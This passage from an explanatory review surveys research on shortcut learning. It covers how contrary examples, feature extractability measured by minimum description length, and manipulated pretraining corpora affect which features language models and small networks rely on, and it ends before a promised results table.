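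Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OPT models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* and tested them on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs. The smallest models did badly however much data they had, as Utama and colleagues had found with RoBERTa. Larger models often did as well on HANS as on the original task, and more training data improved them on both. The choice of checkpoint (a saved version of the model from partway through training) also mattered. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 examples and kept the checkpoint with the best score on the original task, only the largest models did well on HANS. When they chose by HANS score instead, some smaller models did too. Those smaller models had learned a better rule at some point in training, but choosing checkpoints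 by the original task alone discarded it.

### A task with only two features

In NLI it is hard to say which rule a model has moved to, because so many are available. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem with a made-up task in which a network labels sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The spurious feature is always whether the sequence contains the number 2. The target feature is one of four:

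| Target feature | Shortened example |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 2 2 11 12 4 |
| Its first and last numbers are the same | 2 4 11 12 2 |
| It has the same number twice in a row anywhere | 11 12 2 2 4 |

The list runs from easiest to hardest for the network to detect, measured by minimum description length. This is roughly the amount of information needed to predict the feature from the sequences. The network was a small LSTM with about 13 million parameters and no pretraining.

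Jha and colleagues started with 100,000 training sequences that had both features and 100,000 that had neither, so the two rules fitted equally well. They then added two kinds of contrary examples. Spurious-only examples (their "weak-only") contain a 2 but lack the target feature, and are labelled 0. Target-only examples ("strong-only") have the target feature but no 2, and are labelled 1. The number of each kind was 0, 10, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000, 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000, which gave 100 combinations. With four target features and three runs each, they planned 1,200 models, but nine runs failed, leaving 1,191.

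Each model's test contained 10,000 sequences of each of the four kinds and used a different set of numbers from training, so memorizing particular neighbouring pairs during training would not help.

Multiple regressions gave a first summary. The coefficients below are standardized, so they show each effect's direction and relative strength, not a change in percentage points.

| Added examples | Accuracy on spurious-only | Accuracy on target-only | Accuracy on both features | Accuracy on neither feature |
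|---|---|---|---|---|
| More spurious-only | 0.37 | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.44 | −0.11 |
| More target-only | −0.14 | 0.46 | 0.28 | −0.72 |

Each kind of contrary example mainly improved accuracy on tests of its own kind. Spurious-only examples, which most applied work uses, had no detectable effect on target-only accuracy. Both kinds also reduced accuracy on some other tests. For instance, larger numbers of spurious-only examples were associated with lower accuracy on sequences that have both features, which the model had got right when it used the original shortcut.

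The exact sizes of the effects are less trustworthy than the pattern. The regressions control for the balance of labels, but the added examples change that balance, so it's hard to say what a coefficient holds fixed. A straight line also can't describe the effect of the added examples, which first hurt and then helped.

### How answers can change while the rule still uses only the shortcut

The next table gives the accuracy in percent that a model would get by following each of several rules perfectly.

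| Rule | Both | Neither | Spurious only | Target only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if there is a 2, otherwise 0 (the original shortcut) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Always 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 only if both features are present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 1 if the target feature is present | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first three rules don't use the target feature. Suppose a network that responds only to the number 2 begins to answer 1 on 30% of the sequences without a 2. Its answers on these sequences don't depend on whether the target feature is present, so its accuracy on "target only" rises from 0% to 30% while its accuracy on "neither" falls from 100% to 70%. For any network that responds only to the 2, these two accuracies add up to 100%, as do its accuracies on "both" and "spurious only". If either sum is clearly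 above 100%, the network is using something other than the 2.

With up to about 2,000 target-only examples, or 1% of the original training set, accuracy generally rose on sequences with the target feature, whether or not they also had the other feature, and fell or stayed level on sequences without it. The gains and losses offset each other, so the networks were answering 1 more often without getting better at detecting the target feature. Jha and colleagues read this as a shift from "no 2 means 0" towards "no 2 means 1". Accuracy rose on all four kinds of sequence together only when there were more target-only examples.

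Their reading describes the test answers well, but the networks can't have followed the rule "no 2 means 1" on the training data. With 2,000 target-only examples and 100,000 with neither feature, that rule would be wrong on about 98% of the training sequences without a 2. Elsewhere in the paper, Jha and colleagues suggest a more likely mechanism. The networks may learn patterns, such as particular pairs of numbers, that give the right answers on the contrary examples in training but don't work on new numbers. Such a network could answer 1 more often on the test, almost regardless of the sequence.

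Adding spurious-only examples had roughly the opposite effect. A small number of them shifted the networks' answers towards 0 for sequences containing a 2. With larger numbers, networks trained on the two hardest features came to resemble the fourth rule in the table, with perfect accuracy on everything except target-only sequences. They seemed to use the target feature when a 2 was present but still answer 0 when there was no 2.

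### When the intended feature is hard to detect

For the easiest feature, containing a 1, the network learned the intended rule even when sequences with both features outnumbered spurious-only ones by 10,000 to 1. For the hardest feature, a number repeated anywhere in the sequence, the network dropped the shortcut without adopting the intended rule, even when there were as many spurious-only examples as examples with both features. Neither the presence of a 2 nor the presence of a repeated number predicted its answers well. It came closer to the intended rule only when there were also a great many target-only examples.

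The effect of each kind of contrary example depended on how many there were of the other. With 0 or 10 target-only examples, adding up to 100,000 spurious-only examples did not improve target-only accuracy on this feature. With around 1% target-only examples, adding spurious-only ones sometimes lowered it. This is inconvenient for applied work because target-only examples are usually harder to write.

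It is unclear how far these thresholds apply to language models. Jha and colleagues used one size of training set, so their results don't show whether the change depends on the number of examples (2,000) or their share of the data (1%). Min and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining lowers the threshold considerably, because 405 spurious-only examples, about 0.1% of MNLI, made BERT better at separating entailed from non-entailed pairs. But BERT's accuracy on entailed overlap pairs fell, as accuracy did on the number sequences with both features.

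A model can still rely on a shortcut even when it is larger and more of its training examples contradict the shortcut. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some descriptions included an early suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in 30% of those training cases. The model then scored 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. However, the suggestion was usually right during training, so the training partly rewarded following it.

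Contrary examples that people write can introduce new shortcuts. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of annotators who have to rewrite NLI sentences without negation and fall into another habit that predicts the label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied examples that people had minimally edited to reverse the correct label. Training on them could keep a model from learning useful features the editors had left unchanged, and could strengthen spurious correlations already in the data. *MiMu* (2025) cites research in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others.

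### Which scores to report

A network could switch between shortcuts without changing its overall accuracy, because the first three rules in the table above all average 50%. A tester therefore needs all four separate accuracies in that table, and only the target-only score distinguishes the intended rule from "1 only if both features are present".

Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the dataset covers entailed and non-entailed pairs with the spurious feature but none without it. MNLI accuracy partly fills this gap, but it combines results from many kinds of pairs. Testing for the remaining shortcut would require a separate score for entailed pairs that share little vocabulary.

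Separate scores for the entailed and non-entailed halves of HANS are often more informative than the overall score. In *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts automatically, ordinarily fine-tuned BERT scored 52.4% on HANS overall but 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs. The method raised those scores to 63.8% and 54.3%. The gain on the non-entailed pairs is much larger, but a model could get about 54% on them by guessing, so readers also need the accuracy on entailed pairs to interpret it. Scores for separate constructions are also worth reporting, because an average over all the lexical-overlap pairs would have hidden the reversal on passives.

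## Predicting how much contrary evidence a model needs

In the number-sequence task, a few contrary examples were enough when the network could easily detect the target feature, but even many could fail when that feature was hard to detect. Lovering and colleagues tested whether the same holds for pretrained language models. They hypothesized that a model's use of the target feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature compared with the spurious one, and on how much evidence the training data contain against the spurious one. If so, a researcher could measure beforehand how easily the model can extract each feature and predict which tasks will need many contrary examples.

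They measure the evidence by the spurious-only rate:

spurious-only rate = number of spurious-only training examples / number of training examples

If 100 of the 2,000 sentences in a training set are spurious-only examples, the rate is 5%. The main outcome is the spurious-only error, the share of spurious-only test examples that the model gets wrong. It is 100% for a model that follows the shortcut and 0% for one that follows the target feature.

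The hypothesis may also explain why BERT relies on words shared by the two sentences in NLI, even though probing classifiers can recover who did what to whom from its representations. A probe's accuracy shows that a feature can be recovered, but not how much training that takes. If shared words are much easier to detect, the model may learn to use them first during fine-tuning.

### Measuring how easily a model can learn a feature

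Voita and Titov (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that accuracy can be misleading. They trained probing classifiers on representations from ELMo, an early pretrained model, to predict each word's part of speech. As a control, they trained classifiers to predict tags assigned to words at random. On ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was 93.7% for the real tags and 96.3% for the random ones, even though the classifier could only memorize the random tags.

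Minimum description length (MDL) also counts the effort of learning. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to somebody who already has the inputs. For the same layer of ELMo, it was about 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Voita and Titov describe two ways to calculate it. Lovering and colleagues use the one called the online code, which works as follows:

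1. The sender and receiver agree on a classifier, its starting weights and a training procedure. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block of examples without compression.
2. Both train the classifier on that block. They started from the same weights, so they end up with identical classifiers.
3. The sender uses the classifier's predictions to compress the labels of the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 0.01 bits for a probability of 0.99, 1 bit for 0.5 and 6.6 bits for 0.01.
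4. Both retrain the classifier on all the blocks sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels remain.

Nobody actually sends anything. The researcher trains the classifiers and adds up the costs:

MDL = *n*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels of block *i* + 1)

Here *n*₁ is the number of examples in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *pᵢ* is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct labels of block *i* + 1 after training on blocks 1 to *i*. The sum runs over every block except the last.

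The table shows an invented case with 1,000 examples and two labels. For simplicity, each classifier gives the same probability to every correct label in a block.

| Examples | Easy feature: probability of correct label | Bits | Hard feature: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no classifier yet | 100.0 | no classifier yet | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
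| 201–400 | 0.99 | 2.9 | 0.60 | 147.4 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.90 | 91.2 |
| Total | | 126.8 | | 438.6 |

A small total means the classifier learned the feature from few examples. Lovering and colleagues divide the spurious feature's total by the target feature's to get relative extractability, MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*). If the easy feature here were the spurious one and the hard feature were the target, the ratio would be 126.8 / 438.6, or about 0.29. A ratio above 1 means the target feature is easier to learn than the spurious one.

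Voita and Titov keep the pretrained model fixed and train only a separate classifier. Lovering and colleagues let all of the model's weights change, so their version measures how quickly the model itself learns to detect a feature during fine-tuning.

### Results on number sequences

Lovering and colleagues first used the number sequences. They kept the spurious feature (a 2) and the mix of 200,000 ambiguous training sequences that Jha and colleagues had used, then replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of those sequences with spurious-only ones. The description lengths below are in thousands of bits.

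| Target feature | MDL(*s*) | MDL(*t*) | Ratio of these figures | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.24 | 1.259 |
| Begins with a repeated number | 0.42 | 175.74 | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| Same number twice in a row | 0.37 | 242.20 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| First and last numbers the same | 0.37 | 397.64 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

The two columns of ratios differ slightly. For "contains a 1", 0.36 / 0.29 is 1.24, but the paper gives 1.259 in a table and 1.295 in a figure. Rounding could explain 1.259 but not 1.295, because the largest ratio the rounded lengths allow is 0.365 / 0.285, or 1.28. The lengths are averages over three runs, and an average of three ratios usually differs from a ratio of averages, which may explain the remaining difference. These discrepancies are tiny compared with the difference between tasks, since the ratio for "contains a 1" is over a thousand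 times the ratio for matching first and last numbers.

When the target was "contains a 1", the network made no errors on any kind of test sequence once 0.1% of the training data (200 of 200,000 examples) were spurious-only. The network failed when the target was matching first and last numbers, even with a large share of the training data contradicting the shortcut.

The results separate one easy feature from three hard ones, but the order of the hard ones is less certain. Sending all 200,000 labels without compression would take 200,000 bits, and two of the target features took more than that. Lovering and colleagues attribute this to classifiers that overfitted the small early blocks and then made confident wrong predictions. Description lengths above 200,000 bits therefore partly reflect overconfidence. This may be why Jha and colleagues, using the same measure on a similar network, ranked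 "same number twice in a row" as harder than matching first and last numbers.

### Results on twenty grammar tasks

Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They generated 20 datasets, each with its own pair of features. Seven concern subject-verb agreement. Four concern negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that usually need a negation or something similar before them. Nine concern filler-gap dependencies, in which a word such as "what" takes the place of the verb's object.

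| Target feature | Spurious feature | Both features (grammatical) | Spurious only (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with its subject | Noun before the verb is singular | The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman. | The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman. |
| "Ever" is in a suitable context | Sentence contains a negation | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
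| Gap matches its "wh" word | Main verb is in the past tense | I knew what he recognized yesterday. | I knew what he recognized someone yesterday. |

They tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM that used GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors for single words. Each training set had 2,000 sentences, and the doses were the same seven percentages as before, with three runs at each. For every model and dataset, they recorded the lowest dose at which the F-score exceeded 0.99. A score of 0.99 allows about 20 errors on a test with 1,000 sentences of each of the three kinds they used (both features, neither, and spurious only).

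The table shows rank correlations between this required dose and several measures of extractability. A correlation of −1 would mean that datasets with higher values always needed lower doses. The last column replaces MDL with a similar measure, the area under the curve of the model's error on held-out data during training.

| Model | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | MDL(*s*) alone | MDL(*t*) alone | Ratio by the alternative measure |
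|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.81 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.56 |

All five models needed fewer contrary examples when the target feature was relatively easy to extract. When it was clearly easier to extract than the spurious feature, models tended to follow it even with no contrary examples. The GloVe result is less robust, because it does not hold under the alternative measure. The GloVe model could learn the target feature on its own in only 11 of the 20 datasets.

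For every model except T5, the spurious feature's description length predicted how much contrary evidence was needed much better than the target feature's did. For RoBERTa, the ratio of the two lengths was hardly a better predictor than the spurious feature's length alone. Description length varied far more between datasets for the spurious features than for the target features, so these datasets were not well suited to showing an effect of the target.

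The lowest dose above zero was 0.1%, or two sentences in a training set of 2,000. A result at that dose could depend heavily on which two sentences the program happened to generate, and three runs may not be enough to average that out. The next dose tested was 1%, or 20 sentences. The same percentage meant 200 examples in the number-sequence experiment, and it is again unclear whether the number of contrary examples or their share matters.

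The ratio also doesn't show how many contrary examples a new model will need. T5 generally needed more than the other pretrained models at similar ratios. Lovering and colleagues suspect this was because they added a classification layer to T5, which had been pretrained to answer in text. Their method predicts which tasks will be harder for a given model, but estimating the number of examples would require that model's results on other tasks.

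### How far the correlations can be trusted

With only twenty datasets, the correlations are imprecise. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.77 to −0.07 for GPT-2 and about −0.93 to −0.59 for BERT. The intervals overlap, so the results don't show that extractability matters more for BERT than for GPT-2. The intervals should probably be wider, because the calculation treats the datasets as independent even though they cover only three grammatical phenomena.

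There is also a complication in how Lovering and colleagues measured the target feature. The direct way is to train a classifier to tell target-only examples from examples with neither feature. That is easy with number sequences, but target-only sentences are often hard to generate in natural language. They therefore trained the classifier to tell sentences with both features from spurious-only sentences. They checked this indirect method on the number sequences, where it ranked the four features in the same order as the direct one. The values could differ considerably, though. Matching first and last numbers cost about 398,000 bits by the indirect method and 607,000 by the direct one. (The lengths in the number-sequence table above match the indirect method.)

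The indirect method also makes the prediction less independent of the result. It measures the target feature by fine-tuning the model to output 1 for sentences with both features and 0 for sentences with only the spurious feature. The main experiment trains the same model on the same two kinds of sentence, with the same labels, plus sentences with neither feature. A model that learns quickly in one case should learn quickly in the other, so some correlation between the prediction and the result is to be expected.

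This objection does not apply to the spurious feature. Its description length is measured on the task of distinguishing spurious-only sentences from sentences with neither feature. The main experiment labels both "ungrammatical", so learning to distinguish them does not directly help the model in that experiment. Since the spurious feature's description length was the better predictor for four of the five models, the relation is probably not just a product of the indirect method.

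The language tests contain no target-only sentences, so a model with a low required dose may still answer "grammatical" only when both features are present. The number-sequence tests included target-only cases, and Lovering and colleagues note that networks could become accurate on sequences with both features while still failing on target-only ones. The required dose in the language experiments is therefore best read as the point where a model stops treating the spurious feature as sufficient.

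*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) measures a network's preference between rules directly, using description length, so it doesn't need to predict one result from another. Networks were trained on examples that fit two rules. The paper then calculates how many nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits) each network needs to encode further examples labelled by each rule. The network prefers the rule that needs fewer. In one task, the only training example had 40 copies of one symbol as input and 40 copies of another as output. An LSTM then needed 0.01 nats to encode new examples of "output as many symbols as the input has", but 97.5 nats for "always output 40". Transformers had the opposite preference.

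Their measure can also detect a weak preference. In a task that set a structural rule against a positional one, only 5% of that LSTM's runs followed the structural rule perfectly, and none followed the positional rule. The description length was 31 nats for the structural rule and 62 for the positional one, which shows a clear preference for structure. However, the measure requires retraining the network as each new block of data arrives, so it amounts to running a dose experiment, whereas Lovering and colleagues wanted to predict the outcome of one.

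### Repeating the test with reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with a different kind of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning. GPT-2 completed film reviews from their opening words, and a second model scored the tone of the text. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text when the prompt contained the target feature and for negative text when it did not. The last column shows what share of the training prompts had to be spurious-only before GPT-2 earned a high reward on such prompts.

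| Target feature of the prompt | Spurious feature | Ratio MDL(*s*)/MDL(*t*) | Dose needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | begins with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of 10 | contains the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | begins with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after any hash sign | hash sign | 1.33 | none |
| Dollar sign, before any hash sign | hash sign | 1.58 | none |
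| Begins with a dash | even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | none |

The rows follow the order the hypothesis predicts. The top and bottom rows are especially useful because they contain the same two features in opposite roles. GPT-2 readily used the dash when it was the target feature, and needed a very large amount of contrary evidence to stop using it when it was spurious.

The 50% result in the top row probably overstates what GPT-2 learned. At that dose, only a quarter of the training prompts have the target feature, and the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, which would also earn a high reward on spurious-only prompts without using the target feature.

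More contrary evidence raised the reward on target-only prompts in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks it did not lead GPT-2 to the right behaviour. As in Jha and colleagues' experiments, evidence against the spurious feature did not reliably teach the model to use the target feature alone. The evidence is also thin, because there were only six tasks of this kind and four similar ones about toxic text, and Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that earned low rewards on prompts with neither feature. They found similar results with a larger GPT-2, but used the smaller model's description lengths for it.

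They also repeated the number-sequence experiment, training a small transformer to write rising or falling digits. The target features had the same order of difficulty as in Lovering and colleagues' experiment, and the harder ones still needed more evidence. But the ratios ranged only from 1.01 to 0.29, a factor of about 3.5 instead of 1,000. The size of the ratio therefore depends heavily on the network and the data, so a ratio of 0.3 from one experiment can't be compared directly with 0.3 from another.

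### Changing extractability directly

Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Something else could make a feature easy to extract and also lead the model to use it. For example, a feature marked by one word in a fixed position may be easy to extract, and contrary examples may also make its role unusually clear. To test for a causal effect, a researcher has to make a feature easier or harder to extract without changing how well it predicts the label, then see whether the model relies on it more or less.

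In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did this outside language. They built artificial data with two features and controlled how well each predicted the label and how strong its signal was in the input. Small networks relied on the stronger signal more than a statistically ideal classifier would, even when it was the less reliable of the two. An image network shown a coloured circle and a coloured square also relied too heavily on the circle's colour when the circle was larger but its colour was less informative. This is good evidence that ease of extraction can change which features a network uses. However, these networks had no pretraining, and Hermann and colleagues changed the input rather than what a model had already learned about it.

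Pretraining can also change which feature a network adopts first. In *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, Chiang (2021) trained small networks on a task where a spurious feature predicted the label 96% of the time and a target feature always predicted it. In one version, the networks took an average of 1,953 training steps to reach perfect accuracy. After pretraining to predict the spurious feature from the target feature, much as BERT predicts a hidden word from its context, they took 857. When the spurious feature was useless for predicting the label, pretraining made no appreciable difference (392 steps and 407). These results fit the hypothesis, but Chiang did not measure extractability separately, so the cause could be some other effect of pretraining.

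The closest causal test in language is *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers from scratch on facts about people, such as birthplaces, written in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The paper tested whether a model could recall in one language a fact it had seen only in the other. The language of the sentence is the spurious feature here, because some cities and years are more common in one language than in the other.

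Blum and colleagues added facts that made the distribution of cities and years more or less equal between the languages, which changed how well the language predicted the answer. Recall across languages was worst when the distribution was least equal. They then compared two groups of models that read text letter by letter. One group saw both languages in lower case, and the other saw one of them in capitals, which made the language easy to recognize. When the same share of facts appeared in both languages, the lower-case models did better. Facts that appear in both languages weaken the link between language and answer, so they act similarly to contrary examples. The result therefore fits the hypothesis that a model needs more contrary evidence when the spurious feature is easier to detect.

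Writing one language in capitals also leaves the two languages with few shared letters outside the names, so a model can reuse less of what it learns in one when processing the other. That could reduce recall across languages even if the model never used the language as a clue.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) suggests that extractability and evidence are harder to separate than the hypothesis implies. It found that a measure of how available a shortcut is to a network rose when the shortcut predicted the label better, and that the measure could miss a second shortcut that the network learned later. Lovering and colleagues' method partly avoids the first problem because it measures each feature on examples where the other is constant. The second problem is more serious for ordinary datasets, which rarely contain only one spurious feature.

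Extractability may also explain little when the models are trained differently. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with different scoring functions. Probes recovered features of writing style, such as word length and punctuation, equally well from all the models, although the models' performance differed fourfold. The study attributes this gap to how the models use the features. Its results do not contradict those of Lovering and colleagues, because its probes measured how accurately the features could be recovered, not how much training that took.

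No one seems to have published a direct repeat of the dose experiment on newer language models in 2025 or 2026. Lovering and colleagues suggested a causal version, in which a model first trains on another task, such as parsing sentences, to make grammatical features easier to extract. The researcher would then measure the description lengths again and fine-tune the model on the original ambiguous data with each dose of contrary examples. If extractability is the cause, the required dose should fall most on the tasks whose target features became easier to extract. Comparison with a second copy, given the same amount of extra training on an unrelated task, would show how much of the change came from training for longer.

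## Placing contrary evidence in pretraining text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers introduced the contrary examples after the model had already learned English from text they did not control. When 405 extra sentence pairs made BERT rely less on shared words, something in its pretraining must have prepared it, but the experiment could not show what. To find out, researchers can change the pretraining text itself. They then know exactly how often each word or construction appeared in training, but they have to train a new model for every condition.

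### The procedure

1. Choose a construction, such as agreement between subject and verb.
2. Search the corpus for sentences that already give evidence about it, and remove them. An invented word makes this search unnecessary, because the corpus cannot contain it.
3. Insert a set number of sentences that give the evidence, making a separate version of the corpus for each number, including zero.
4. Train a model from scratch on each version, with the same design and settings, and preferably several times from different random starting weights.
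5. Compare the models on minimal pairs.

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one small respect, which makes one grammatical and the other not, such as "The section adds nothing" and "The section add nothing". A typical language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the sentence's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The model gets the pair right if it scores the grammatical sentence higher, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The test needs no labels and no fine-tuning. Because the two sentences share nearly all their words, most effects of word frequency cancel out, except those of the words that differ.

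### How often a model needs to see a verb

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained BERT models from scratch on 2.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs, then put some back so that the singular and plural forms of each verb occurred equally often, between 1 and 10,000 times each. They then hid the verb in test sentences and checked which form BERT preferred.

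Errors fell steadily as the verbs became more frequent. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT needs 10 to 100 examples of a form to learn whether it is singular or plural. In principle one could be enough, since "All of the dogs dax" shows that "dax" is plural.

They then held one of the two forms at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other. The more common the competing form was, the more often BERT chose it where it was wrong. Choosing the more common form is a shortcut, and sentences with the rarer form are the contrary examples. Probing classifiers identified a verb's number about equally well regardless of the ratio between the forms, so BERT encoded the information but did not always use it.

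The size of the frequency effect is clearest in an earlier analysis that did not alter the training data. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct verb form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the imbalance was reversed. These rates compare different verbs, which may differ in ways other than frequency, so the evidence that frequency is a cause comes from the altered corpora.

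These doses measure something different from those in the fine-tuning experiments, because the 10 to 100 examples taught BERT a fact about one verb, while it seems to have learned the agreement rule from the rest of the corpus. On the nonsensical sentences, its error rate was 17.6% for subject-verb pairs that had never occurred together in training, only slightly above the 15.6% for pairs that had.

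### Direct and indirect evidence about invented words

A learner can also pick up a fact about a word from sentences unlike the test sentence. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, measured how many such sentences a model needs. They added sentences with invented words to 16 million words of Wikipedia and trained a small version of RoBERTa on the result. They included each sentence 0, 1, 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 times. The experiment covered seven grammatical phenomena, including the two below.

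| Evidence | Relation to the test sentence | Gender of "wug" | "Wug" as a verb with an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | identical | wug has devoted herself | some trees wugged the car |
| Lexically indirect | same structure, other words | wug is painting herself | no street can wug the city |
| Syntactically indirect | different structure and words | wug judges her work | every lion hunts what no prey can wug |
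| Wrong sentence in the test pair | | wug has devoted himself | some trees wugged |

Direct evidence generally improved scores, though a model can benefit from it by memorizing the test sentence. Lexically indirect evidence worked more slowly for four of the seven phenomena and failed for the other three, including gender. Even 100 occurrences of a sentence like "wug is painting herself" did not teach the model to prefer "wug has devoted herself". Syntactically indirect evidence rarely helped.

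For verbs that take an object, adding more syntactically indirect evidence made the model worse. In the sentence about the lion, "what" is the object of "wug", but no word follows the verb. Oba and colleagues suggest that the model learned that nothing comes after "wug", which would lead it to prefer "some trees wugged". If so, the model learned a surface rule from the inserted sentences instead of the intended one, as sometimes happened with contrary examples in fine-tuning.

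Oba and colleagues' checks also show why the version with no insertions is needed as a baseline. A model that had never seen the invented verbs already scored about 90% on the test of verbs with objects, so a high score there is not evidence of learning. Baseline scores also depended on the form of the invented word. They mainly used arbitrary tags that the model treated as single units, and without any inserted sentences, models scored 47% on agreement between words like "this" and these nouns. When the nouns were pronounceable words with "-s" added in the plural, the score rose to 89–91%, probably because the ending alone revealed which nouns were plural.

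### Learning an exception from what never occurs

English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting". Most have probably never heard either verb in the passive, so that absence alone cannot explain the difference. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, tested two explanations. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, a learner who often meets a verb in the active but never in the passive concludes that the passive is wrong. According to the affectedness hypothesis, whether a verb can be passive depends on whether the action changes its object, as dropping a cup does and lasting an hour does not.

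The researchers trained models with GPT-2's design and 117 million parameters on 100 million words of web text, using five random starting points for each version of the corpus. They measured the "passive drop", the amount by which a sentence's score falls when it changes from active to passive. Across 28 verbs, the models' passive drops correlated at about 0.9 with the drops in people's ratings, so the text contained enough evidence to learn most of the pattern.

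To test entrenchment, Leong and Linzen first removed passive sentences from the training data. They cut the occurrences of "drop" from 3,279 active and 1,146 passive to 3,253 and 18, which matched the active-to-passive ratio of "last". In all twelve experiments of this kind, the altered verb's passive drop increased by 2 to 4 points, but it usually stayed well below the passive drop of the matched verb. The ratio is therefore only part of the evidence the models use.

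In a further experiment, the researchers inserted an invented verb in up to 2,000 active sentences and no passive ones. The verb's passive drop, the gap between its active and passive scores, grew with the number of sentences, as entrenchment predicts. However, the models also gave higher scores to sentences with the verb as it appeared more often in training. The gap may have widened because active scores rose more than passive scores, rather than because the models learned to treat the passive as wrong.

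The same experiment does not support the affectedness hypothesis, although Leong and Linzen write in their summary that both hypotheses were supported. Some models were trained on data where the new verb appeared only in sentences whose action strongly affects its object, such as robbing a shop, and others on data where it appeared only in sentences without such an effect, such as one property bordering another. The hypothesis predicts a smaller passive drop for the first group, but the drop was larger. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049) and could have arisen because the two groups had different test sentences. The support for affectedness comes from another experiment, in which Leong and Linzen put "cost", "last" and "resemble" into sentences that originally contained verbs like "drop". This reduced the passive drop for "cost" and "resemble" but not consistently for "last".

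### Taking the direct evidence out

Filtered-corpus training removes the examples of a construction without replacing them, to test whether a model needs direct examples. According to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), this had little effect on models' judgements of grammaticality, which suggests that they can learn a good deal from related constructions. Filtered-corpus training also serves as the comparison condition for insertion, which tests how much direct examples help.

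*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules without innate constraints. The researchers built corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech, to match what children hear by about age five. They removed the direct evidence for two rules from one version and put it back at its natural rate in the other. For question formation, the evidence was questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", which contradict the rule of moving the first auxiliary to the front. These made up about 0.22% of all sentences in the second version. For reflexives, the evidence was sentences with at least two nouns or pronouns before a word like "herself", which made up about 0.07%.

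Their test has 4,500 minimal pairs covering four phenomena:

- **Questions:** "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" / "Did the man who the boy see will leave?"
- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" / "The boy said the girl likes himself"
- **Islands** (structures that a question word cannot be moved out of): "What did the girl see that he likes?" / "What did the girl see whether he likes?"
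- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" / "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over three runs, for models with GPT-2's design. The last column shows results for the published GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text.

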